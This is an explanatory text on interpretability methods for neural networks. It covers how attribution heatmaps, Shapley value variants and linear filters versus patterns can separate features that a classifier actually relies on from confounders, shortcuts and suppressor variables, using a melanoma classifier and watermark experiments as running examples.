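# Separating causal features from confounders in neural network explanations

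## What it means for a model to use a feature

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for how likely a mole is to be cancerous. Engineers give it labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs match the labels. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, it can be accurate without anyone knowing which properties of the photograph its output depends on. This matters in practice because collections of photographs contain coincidences. If most pictures of cancerous moles also show a ruler, a network can match the labels well by detecting rulers, and its accuracy will drop in a clinic where nobody uses one.

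Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods for finding out what a network's output depends on. Attribution methods score the individual pixels of the input. Other methods try to split the numbers inside the network into a part that the prediction depends on and a part that only accompanies it in the data. Both run into difficulty because "this feature matters" can mean several things, and when features correlate, a feature can matter in one sense but not in another.

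### Layers, directions and heatmaps

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers and produces a new list of numbers, its activations. The list a layer produces for one input is that input's representation at that layer. A representation with 512 activations is a point in 512-dimensional space. A direction is one axis through that space, and it can be a single activation, such as the third, or a mix, such as 0.6 times the third plus 0.8 times the ninth. A subspace is several axes taken together.

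Here, a concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "ruler in the picture". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more widely and includes concepts that have no natural human description. Researchers look for concepts in directions because a single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. If a concept has a direction, its strength in a given input is easy to compute as the sum of each activation multiplied by the direction's matching entry. With the direction above, if the third activation is 2 and the ninth is 1, the strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Barez and colleagues list the idea that concepts have directions among the field's unproven hypotheses. In a weaker version, only some concepts have them.

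An attribution heatmap scores each pixel in a photograph by its contribution to the prediction and overlays the scores on the photograph. In the simplest variant, the score is a gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if the pixel grew slightly brighter. A bright patch shows where the high-scoring pixels are. Because the method scores pixels rather than concepts, the viewer has to guess whether the network responded to an outline, a colour or a shadow there.

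### A classifier with four features

The rest of this section uses the example of a network that receives photographs of moles, taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, and produces a score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. We will consider four features of the photographs.

The first feature is the shape of the lesion. *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* includes the "ABCDE" checklist for melanoma, which begins with asymmetry and an irregular border. Shape is informative, and the network uses it. The second feature is a dark microscope rim around the picture, which is common in the training photos of melanoma and rare in the others. The network uses this too. The third feature, a printed timestamp, is in none of the training photos. It appears only in photos later used to examine the network, where it accompanies the rim, and the network's score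 does not depend on it.

The rim and the timestamp come from *ICON decomposition*, in which Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted both into a public collection of skin photographs. They reason that a network cannot have learned to rely on an artifact that was in no training photo. That rules out a learned link between the timestamp and melanoma, but the network could still respond to an unfamiliar row of digits in some other way. The timestamp's lack of effect is therefore an assumption in this example, and in practice an auditor would have to check it.

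The last feature is lighting, which alone carries no information about who has melanoma. The colour of a mole is also on the checklist, but the colour that a camera records depends on the lamp. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) isolates this effect using rendered images where the true pigment is known and only the light varies. Estimates from small patches of skin had substantial biases that depended on the lighting. Many systems therefore correct colour before classification, and *Towards Better Dermoscopic Image Feature Representation Learning for Melanoma Classification* (2022) calls the step typical. The network in the example has no such step and has learned to do the correction itself. It estimates the lamp's tint from the healthy skin and adjusts for it when processing the mole.

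### Two meanings of "causal"

Painting the rim out of a melanoma photo lowers the network's score but doesn't change the patient's diagnosis. The rim is therefore a cause of the network's output but not of the disease, and a sentence like "the rim has a causal effect on the prediction" is true only if "prediction" means the number the network computes.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize the separation by giving each feature two variables, one for the object's true property and one for the value the algorithm receives. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can change the second without changing the first. The resulting change in output shows how the algorithm depends on that input, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world.

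A shortcut is causal in the first sense but not in the second. Some legitimate features aren't causal in the second sense either. Lesion shape is one example, because melanoma, the target, makes the border ragged, and not the reverse. Shape is still a more stable feature than the rim because it depends on how the tumour grows, which is much the same in every hospital, while the rim depends on who took the photo and with which instrument, which can change when a hospital buys new equipment.

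*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) examines when a feature's effect on a model's output matches its effect in the world. It defines the effect on the output as the difference between the output with the feature present and the output with it absent, with all other features held constant. Under certain conditions, this difference can be interpreted as the feature's direct effect on the real outcome. Unobserved variables are the main threat to this interpretation. The practical stakes are clearest when people use explanations to choose actions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Doctors who use its explanation to choose treatments assume that whatever lowers the predicted risk also lowers the real risk. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible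 to carry such recommendations over from the model's output to the real outcome.

### Confounders, shortcuts and suppressors

The arrows between features and target give exact definitions. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, define confounding as the case where an unobserved variable influences both an input feature and the target, which makes the feature informative about the target. In the example the unobserved variable is the clinic:

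rim ← clinic → melanoma

A specialist clinic uses an instrument that leaves a rim in its photographs, and it also sees more patients with melanoma. The clinic influences the label through selection, by determining which patients end up in the collection, and not because being photographed there causes melanoma. Strictly, the clinic is the confounder and the rim is a confounded feature, although many papers call the rim itself the confounder.

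The diagram describes the data but does not include the network. The rim becomes a shortcut when the network learns to use it, which adds an arrow from the rim to the network's output. A network could be trained on the same confounded data and ignore the rim. The network in the example did learn the shortcut, so it will give false alarms at any clinic that photographs healthy moles through the same instrument.

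Lesion shape has the plain diagram melanoma → shape. Lighting has a different one:

melanoma → recorded colour ← lighting

Recorded colour is a collider because two arrows point to it. Lighting is a suppressor, which means it has no association with melanoma, but a good model needs it to remove the lamp's effect from recorded colour, which is associated with melanoma. Haufe and colleagues give the medical example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model that includes age will interpret blood pressure more accurately, even though age alone does not predict the disease. They also name lighting as a likely suppressor in image classification.

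Suppressors make "using a feature" harder to define. Suppose a yellowish lamp adds 3 units of yellow everywhere, and the network estimates that amount from the healthy skin and subtracts it from the mole. Changing the lamp shifts mole and skin together, so the subtraction still comes out right and the score stays the same. Editing only the healthy skin in the image file makes the network subtract the wrong amount, which changes the score. The output therefore depends on the lighting cue in the photo but not on the lamp in the room. Haufe and colleagues study an idealised case of this kind, in which the model's output is statistically independent of a suppressor the model needs, and conclude that phrases like "basing its decision on a feature" are themselves in doubt. (The section on separating the signal from what a detector cancels covers the weights behind such a cancellation.) In the rest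 of this section, reliance on lighting means dependence on the cue in the photo.

### Two places where confounding enters

Correlation can do damage at two separate points, and the remedies have nothing in common.

In the training data, the rim correlates with melanoma because of the clinic, and the network learns to use the rim. A good explanation should reveal this defect in the network, and fixing it requires different data or training.

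Explanations are also computed from data. Rane and colleagues call the labelled examples used for this the auditing dataset, as distinct from the training set. Because training is over, correlations in the auditing dataset cannot change what the network has learned, but they can change the explanation's scores. If timestamps accompany rims in the auditing photos, a method may attribute the rim's effect to the timestamp. An engineer who believed this faulty explanation would remove the timestamps and leave the rim in place. An auditing dataset can also cause a method to miss a shortcut. If the dataset contains no rims, a score that compares photos with and without a rim cannot detect the network's reliance on rims.

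Janzing and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small numerical case, adapted here to the rim and timestamp example. A simplified network outputs 1 if the rim is present and 0 if not, and ignores the timestamp. Half the auditing photos have both rim and timestamp, and the other half have neither. The average output is ½, so the output for a photo with both is ½ above average. A popular method uses Shapley values to divide this difference between the features. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected output.

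When the method reveals only the timestamp, it must fill in the rim. If it fills it in from only the photos with a timestamp, all of which have a rim, the expected output rises from ½ to 1 and the timestamp gets a credit of ½. If the rim is revealed first, the timestamp gets 0. The average is ¼, so the timestamp gets as much credit as the rim even though the model doesn't use it. If the method instead fills in the rim from all the photos, revealing the timestamp leaves the expected output at ½. The timestamp then gets no credit in either order, and the rim gets the whole ½.

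Janzing and colleagues argue for the second option because it corresponds to setting the network's inputs by hand. Their argument seems right when the question is what the network responds to. But the option requires the network to score photos with a timestamp and no rim, a combination that no auditing photo contains, and the network may behave oddly on them.

### Encoded and relied on

The same confusion arises inside the network. A concept is encoded in a representation if one can recover it from the activations. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to read the concept from a layer. Reliance is a different property, and for it Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, ask whether the network's answer would change if the concept changed. A network that screens résumés may represent the applicant's gender without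 its score depending on it. Reading a résumé can show that it mentions gender, but determining whether the score depends on gender requires examining the network's computation.

The timestamp is visible in the pixels, so the early layers may well encode it, and a later layer may discard it. Rane and colleagues observed this pattern with the rim, in a network whose training images had no rim. A probe can also report a timestamp that the layer does not encode, if the layer encodes a feature that usually appears with it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 auditing photos have a rim and 190 of those also have a timestamp, while no other photo has one. A probe that detects only the rim and answers "timestamp" when it finds one is right 990 times out of 1,000, compared with 810 for always answering "no timestamp".

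A high probe score supports the claim that a concept is encoded or correlates with something encoded. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing does not justify. They also warn that a low score does not prove the concept is absent, since the probe may be too simple to detect it. Removing the concept from the representation and observing the model's behaviour gives better evidence of use. A 2021 study that did this, calling the method amnesic probing, concluded that a property's probe score did not correlate with its importance to the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) starts from that result. However, unchanged behaviour after removal does not prove that the model doesn't use the concept, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

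A model that relies on a feature must encode it somewhere on the way to the output, because each layer can use only what the previous layer passes on. The encoding need not last to the final layer, though. For example, if a network uses a lighting cue to correct colour, later layers can drop the cue once the correction is made. A probe at the last layer would then not detect the cue, even though the score depends on it.

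### What an explanation should show

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) address this ambiguity by asking when a feature is irrelevant. It can be irrelevant because the model's function does not depend on it, because it has no statistical association with the target, because the best possible predictor does no worse without it, or because changing it in the world does not change the target. They prove that some of these coincide under special conditions. For instance, if someone assigned rims to photos by coin toss, association and causal effect would agree. Photo collections are not made that way, and the four features in the example get different answers. The table assumes that rims occur with melanoma in the auditing photos as they did in the training photos.

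| Question | Lesion shape | Microscope rim | Timestamp | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score change if this alone changes in the photo? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Does it go with melanoma in the auditing photos? | yes | yes | yes, through the rim | no |
| Does it help a predictor that already has the other features? | yes | yes, while the clinics keep their habits | no | yes, by correcting colour |
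| Would changing it change the patient's disease? | no | no | no | no |

An explanation of the network should include both shape and the rim. It should also distinguish them by how each came to be associated with melanoma, which a score alone cannot do. It should omit the timestamp. The correlation between timestamps and rims is worth knowing, but it is a fact about the auditing photos rather than the network.

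Researchers disagree about whether lighting should count as important. Janzing and colleagues want a score of zero for inputs that the function ignores, so lighting, which it uses, gets credit. Haufe and colleagues hold that, for the purposes people usually have in mind, a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, which rules lighting out. Their reason is that readers could otherwise be misled. For example, a physician who sees the lamp's tint marked as important may reject a sound network, and a researcher looking for new signs of melanoma would follow a false lead. But a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the network uses lighting, since the colour reading fails without it.

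Neither criterion can replace the other. Association alone would admit the timestamp, because it is correlated with melanoma through the rim. Lighting meets the criterion of output dependence, but that criterion alone doesn't reveal that lighting's role is to cancel something. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the user's question has to come before the choice of method. They also say that no single explanation can answer all the questions that a regulator, a physician and a developer bring.

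## What pixel-level attribution can tell apart

An audit of an image classifier often begins with a heatmap, because computing one takes only the network and a photograph. If the network relies on a microscope rim, the heatmap should highlight the rim. Whether a highlighted mark must be a shortcut is harder to determine, and depends partly on how the method assigns its scores.

### How four methods score a pixel

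Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. This gives sensible scores for a linear model but can fail where an output levels off. Suppose a network has one input x, and its output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by comparing the photograph with a reference image, often a black one. It averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the pixel's value minus its reference value. In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is ½ × (2 − 0) = 1. Janzing and colleagues list two useful properties of the method. Its scores add up to the difference in output between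 photograph and reference, and an input that the function ignores always gets 0. However, a pixel that equals its reference value, such as a black pixel with a black reference, also gets 0, even if the network depends on it.

Computing exact Shapley values, which the rim and timestamp example introduced, would require revealing the pixels in every possible order. A photograph has too many pixels for that, so practical methods approximate the values. Gradient SHAP does this by averaging gradients at random points between the photograph and one or more reference images.

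Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Each unit's score is divided among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a score of 3 and received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes back 2 and 1. The resulting pixel scores add up to the network's output, according to *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The LRP-ε variant therefore adds a small constant to the denominator. Another variant, LRP-αβ, handles positive and negative contributions separately.

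### The choice inside a Shapley value

Of the two ways to fill in unrevealed features, the interventional one draws on all the data, and the conditional one draws only on cases that share the revealed values. They gave different results for the timestamp, which always occurred with the rim, and they also differ when the correlation is weaker.

For example, the function f(x1, x2) = x1 ignores x2. Its inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the inputs.

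Under the interventional version, revealing x2 leaves the expected output unchanged in either order, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. Under the conditional version, revealing x2 first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, because x1 averages 0.8 among cases with x2 = 1. Revealing x2 after x1 adds nothing, so x2 gets the average of the two orders, 0.4, and x1 gets (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. In general, the unused input gets half the correlation times its own value. If x2 were −1 instead, it would get −0.4 and x1 would get 1.4.

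These figures follow from formulas for linear models by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* also reports the effect in survey data on 25,535 people. The researchers trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit. Conditional values gave it some because it correlates with the model's inputs, and they gave those inputs less credit than interventional values did.

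Janzing and colleagues argued for the interventional version and against the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package. That theory defined Shapley values conditionally and treated the interventional calculation as an approximation. They warned that bringing the approximation closer to the conditional values would make the explanations worse. Chen and colleagues agree for most uses, but argue that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data.

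They use lending as an example of when to explain the model. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set as many as ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than the conditional one. To show when to explain the data instead, they simulated a search for genes that affect the response to a drug, using real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes.

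Both tests are less decisive than they look. In a linear model, interventional values measure exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average, so they were almost certain to do better in the loan test. The gene test used a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, interventional values also spread credit among them. Part of the problem therefore came from the model rather than the explanation.

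The interventional version has the drawback of using unfamiliar combinations of features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional version has a drawback too, because it needs an additional model of how the features depend on each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, in which setting one feature changes the others as it would in the world. If two features correlate only through a hidden common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, and the result is the same as in the interventional version.

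Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) argue in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that the right measure for correlated inputs depends on the goal: someone choosing which measurements to keep should count shared information as redundant, while someone interpreting a prediction may want to credit every input that carries it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks researchers to state which version they compute. The interventional version seems the better fit for an audit of shortcuts, but a sound definition does not guarantee that the heatmaps people compute in practice show what the model relies on.

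### The horse photographs

In a much-cited success for heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches. On a horse photograph, the neural network's LRP scores were highest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were highest in the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

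The researchers then edited the photographs. Removing the tag considerably weakened the older Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the neural network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had suggested where to edit, but the edits established that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

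Inspecting thousands of heatmaps is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically by similarity. This revealed a shortcut they had missed by eye. The neural network used the padding at the borders of aeroplane photographs, which was mostly plain blue, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

### A controlled test with watermarks

The horse case does not show what the heatmap would look like for a classifier that had seen tags but did not use them as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, the second had it on half of each, and the third had none. They trained networks on each version and examined all of them with the same test photographs.

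They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dog photograph gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. For the heatmaps, they divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average score of all pixels in the photograph. A value of 2 means the watermark's pixels scored twice as high as average. The table gives this relative importance for Integrated Gradients on dog photographs.

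| Watermark in training | AUROC, test marks on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | AUROC, test marks on half of each | AUROC, no test marks | Relative importance, mark visible | Relative importance, mark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| none | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.31 | 1.20 |

The networks in the top row learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped indicating the class, while the AUROC of networks trained with watermarks on half of each class did not fall. Relative importance did not track this shortcut. It was high for every network when the watermark was visible, and highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

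The other attribution methods gave similar values, between about 1.2 and 3.2 on marked photographs. Across all networks, whether the test photograph had a mark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the training marks had followed the class or been evenly spread explained 2% to 3%. A plain edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark a value of 1.58 on dog photographs. Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly highlight salient parts of the picture, meaning those that are bright or sharply outlined.

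To separate the effect of brightness from that of outlines, they reversed the number code so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The pictures carried the same information, and the AUROC figures barely changed. But adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and also under Integrated Gradients for networks trained with watermarks. Adding it still raised the area's relative importance under LRP-αβ and Deconvolution, an older method that sends only positive signals backwards.

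This may be because Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply by the distance from the reference. When the reference is all zeros, a bright pixel scores high under one colour code and low under the other. In networks of this kind, LRP-ε behaves much like gradient times input, which also depends on the pixel's numerical value. If a result reverses when the colours are renumbered, it is hard to interpret as a fact about what the network learned.

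A second experiment varied the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except Deconvolution gave the brightness channel a larger share of importance in bright photographs and a smaller share in dark ones, whether or not the networks had learned brightness as a shortcut.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment is strong evidence against the common inference that a network relies on a watermark as a shortcut if a heatmap highlights it, because heatmaps also highlight the watermark for networks without the shortcut. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that heatmaps are largely independent of the network.

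One reason is that Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discards the sign showing whether a pixel pushed the score towards "dog" or "cat". Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, kept the sign while averaging. They trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, varying the share of zebra photographs that had a watermark, and divided each test photograph into named segments such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". They averaged the signed LRP scores within each segment, so that scores of opposite sign cancelled, and ranked the segments by the size of the average.

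The test photographs all had watermarks, so only the training differed between networks. The watermark's rank rose with the share of zebra photographs in training that had one. It stood out clearly once that share reached 15%, although accuracy barely suffered until the share passed 25%. Heatmaps can therefore carry information about training. But the method needs someone to name "watermark" as a segment. The experiment also had no networks trained with watermarks spread evenly over both classes, so it doesn't show that a high rank must mean a shortcut, only that the rank rises with one. The two studies also used different variants of LRP, so the sign may not be the only reason their results differ.

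The differences in the cat and dog experiment were also small but consistent. Every method assigned the watermark more importance when it had been correlated with the class in training than when it had been spread evenly across classes. LRP-αβ showed the largest gap, 1.94 against 1.62 on dog photographs. Such a gap is easy to detect when averaged over many photographs. However, an auditor usually has only one network, and a score of 1.94 is hard to interpret without a second network trained on balanced data for comparison.

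High scores on the other networks aren't necessarily errors either. A network trained with watermarks on half of each class may use the mark to cancel its effect on the fur underneath, as happened with colour in the lighting example. (The next section explains the theory.) Its output would then depend on the mark even though it hadn't learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that "correcting" such a network could make it less accurate.

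Networks trained without watermarks cannot have learned to cancel them, but the table suggests that watermarks still disturbed these networks, as their AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked photographs to 0.87 and 0.85 on marked ones. Some of the importance that the methods assigned to the mark may therefore reflect real dependence on something unfamiliar. The study also covers only one fairly small type of network and uses the methods' default settings. Tuning them might improve the results, but it usually requires knowing the right answer in advance.

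### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested whether explanations help people who, unlike the researchers in the watermark experiments, don't know where to look. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on this signal, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the network as having the shortcut if its prediction switched to the signal's class for more than 85% of these images, and as normal if it switched for fewer than 10%.

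On tagged images, heatmaps for networks with the shortcut concentrated on the tag. For the hand X-rays, these heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps for normal networks, which did not use the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, an early sign of the false alarms in the cat and dog experiment. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

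The researchers then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks with a shortcut, the median was 4 among participants who saw only predictions. It was 3 among those who also saw heatmaps, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only among those who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of pixels. Heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty networks. Adebayo and colleagues advise using heatmaps to check a suspected visible signal, on images that contain it and for the class associated with it.

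Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting to the similarity measures behind part of this result. One measure compares heatmaps from normal and faulty networks on images without the signal, and high similarity means an unsuspecting user would notice nothing wrong. On artificial heatmaps, the measure gave 0.991 for an ideal method and 0.996 for random noise, so it barely distinguished the two.

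Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three signals, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 of each, and tested it on the rest. On a collection of simple shapes, it identified the networks with the shortcut 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on images without the signal. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the shortcut, but often in a form that people cannot see. This is consistent with the 2% to 3% in the cat and dog experiment, because that experiment reduced each heatmap to one number, while the classifier could use the whole pattern. The method has limited practical use because training the classifier required many networks already known to have the shortcut.

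Later work has moved away from inspecting heatmaps one by one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) uses correlations between importance rankings of image regions to locate possible shortcuts that people cannot see, such as traces of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction to regions of particular training images, and reports that this exposes patch-based shortcuts that ordinary attribution misses when the patches are small.

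### Location without a property

Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that a network depends on the pixels along the edge of a mole. The network could be using the raggedness of the border, its colour, how sharply it fades into the skin, or a surgeon's ink line drawn around it. The first three might be medically relevant and the ink is a shortcut, but the heatmap can't distinguish them because all four are in the same place. A property of the whole photograph, such as lighting, has no particular location for a heatmap to highlight.

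Networks that measure different properties can produce the same heatmap, even with only two pixels. Suppose the pixels have brightness values of 0.6 and 0.2. One network measures brightness by adding the two values, and another measures contrast by subtracting the second from the first. Gradient times input gives scores of 0.6 and 0.2 for the brightness network and 0.6 and −0.2 for the contrast network, so a heatmap of absolute values is identical for both. But if a stronger lamp adds 0.1 to each pixel, the brightness network's output rises by 0.2 while the contrast network's output stays the same.

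Keeping the sign of each score separates the two networks here, but in a full photograph the viewer would have to recognise the property from a pattern of thousands of positive and negative scores. One can instead look for the property inside the network, where brightness and contrast may have different directions even when they occupy the same pixels.

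## Separating the signal from what a detector cancels

To find a property's direction in a layer, researchers usually train a linear model to detect the property and take its weights as the direction. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weights must pick up the property and also cancel anything that would interfere with detecting it, so an input unrelated to the property can have a large weight.

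### Two sensors and a subtraction

Suppose a doctor wants to measure a brain signal s. A scalp sensor, x1, records the signal plus twice the electrical interference d in the room. A reference sensor, x2, records only the interference:

x1 = s + 2d

x2 = d

The signal and the interference are independent, and the model's target is y = s. The best weights are 1 and −2, because x1 − 2·x2 = s + 2d − 2d = s. Someone who judged a sensor's importance by the size of its weight would conclude that the reference sensor matters twice as much as the scalp sensor. Yet the reference sensor's covariance with the target, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, is zero.

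Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for models of brain recordings. In their terms, s is the signal and d is a distractor. The weights form a filter, which extracts the target from the data. The pattern is the direction in which the data change when the target changes, and it has one entry per input:

pattern = cov(x, y) / var(y)

If s and d each have variance 1, the covariance with y is 1 for the scalp sensor and 0 for the reference sensor, so the pattern is (1, 0). When the brain signal rises by 1, the scalp reading rises by 1 and the reference reading doesn't change.

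Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that the distractor largely determines the filter's direction. Here the distractor is the interference, which reaches the sensors in a ratio of 2 to 1, and the filter has to give zero for that mixture. If the interference reached both sensors equally, the best weights would be 1 and −1, even though the signal had not changed. If instead the signal reached both sensors equally, so that x1 = s + 2d and x2 = s + d, the best weights would be −1 and 2. This is the original filter with its sign reversed, but the pattern has changed from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so the weights alone cannot show where the signal is. Filter and pattern coincide only in special cases, such as when the noise is equally strong in every input and uncorrelated between them.

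One can also compute a pattern without labels by replacing y with the model's output. For the original filter this again gives (1, 0), because the output equals s. For a worse model with weights 1 and −1, the output is s + d and the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5), which correctly shows that interference leaks into the output. A pattern computed from the true labels would still be (1, 0), because it describes the data rather than the model.

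### Whether the reference sensor is important

The reference sensor is a suppressor, like the lighting in the melanoma example. Attribution methods give it very different scores. The table shows these scores for a recording with s = 1 and d = 1, so x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and the output is 1. The scores assume that s and d follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Method | Scalp sensor | Reference sensor |
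|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The conditional Shapley value is small here but not zero, because the reference reading adds information once the scalp reading is known. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives such scores for a similar problem with two classes and correlated noise. All of these methods except the pattern assigned importance to the suppressor. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values between cases and measures how much the error grows. In the sensor example, shuffling the reference readings raises the average squared error from 0 to 8, and shuffling the scalp readings raises it to 10.

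Besides the pattern, a few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero importance. One of them plots the model's average output at each value of a feature, and that average is the same at every value of a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues attribute these methods' success to their use of correlations in the data. Using correlations is not enough, however, because conditional Shapley values also use them and still give the suppressor nonzero importance.

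The dispute over lighting also divides the scores, which differ on whether a suppressor should receive credit. Wilming, Haufe and their co-authors require a statistical association with the target, so they count credit for a suppressor as a false positive. They admit that real suppressors are rarely completely uncorrelated with the target, and that the right score is then unclear.

Janzing and colleagues' criterion is whether the output depends on the feature, and Fel and colleagues define reliance the same way. The output here depends on the reference reading, since setting that reading to 0 changes the output from 1 to 3.

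The two sides do seem to contradict each other on one point. A counterfactual explanation lists the smallest change to the inputs that would flip a decision, and for this kind of model that change includes the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues warn that a reader may "erroneously" infer that the suppressor correlates with the decision or even causally influences it. They are right about the correlation, but whether they are right about causal influence depends on what changes.

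| Change | x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 1, d = 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The interference stops (d = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone sets x2 to 0 in the data file | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The brain signal doubles (s = 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

As with the lamp and the edited photo, changing the interference in the room does not affect the output, but changing the number in the data file does. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, also says that suppressors can influence predictions and objects only to calling them important. The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "important". A doctor who wants to know which sensor picks up the brain signal needs the pattern, while an engineer considering unplugging the reference sensor needs the filter.

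The pattern doesn't test reliance, though, because it can also be nonzero for an input the model ignores. For example, a third sensor might record s plus its own noise. The other two already recover s exactly, so the best weight for the third is 0. Its pattern entry is still 1 because its readings rise with the output.

| Input | Weight | Pattern | Weight × pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp sensor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
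| Reference sensor | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unused third sensor | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, an input gets credit only if the model uses it and it varies with the model's output. Kindermans and colleagues reserve the word "attribution" for this product, and treat the filter, the signal and the attribution as complementary information about a model. The product is useful for finding which inputs bring the signal into the output, but it doesn't show that the model would fail without the reference sensor.

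### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A neural network contains many small linear models, since each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the networks that Kindermans and colleagues studied, a rectifier then passes on the sum if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. They extended the pattern to such networks in four steps:

1. Run training images through the finished network, and record each unit's inputs x and its weighted sum y = w·x.
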